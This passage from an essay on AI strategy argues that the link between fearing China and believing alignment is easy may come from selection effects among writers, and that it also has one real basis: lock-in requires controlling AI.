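But the pattern could appear even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose that half of 100 experts fear China, half think alignment is easy, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 25 fear China and think alignment is easy, so they want to race. Another 25 don't fear China and think alignment is hard, so they want restraint. The other 50 have both worries or neither, so they have no simple policy to recommend. If only the experts with a simple policy write essays, every published author who fears China will also think alignment is easy. Selection like this affects private conversations too. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most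 about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it.

There is also one good reason for the two views to go together, which is that a dictator can't use AI to rule forever without controlling it. Someone who thinks control is nearly impossible should therefore worry less about lock-in. If a Chinese winner had a 30% chance of controlling its AI instead of 90%, the benefit of preventing its victory would fall by two-thirds, other things being equal. But the difficulty of controlling AI doesn't make a government any less hostile. Similarly, an invasion of Taiwan might lead someone to fear Beijing more, but it wouldn't be evidence about how hard it is to align AI.
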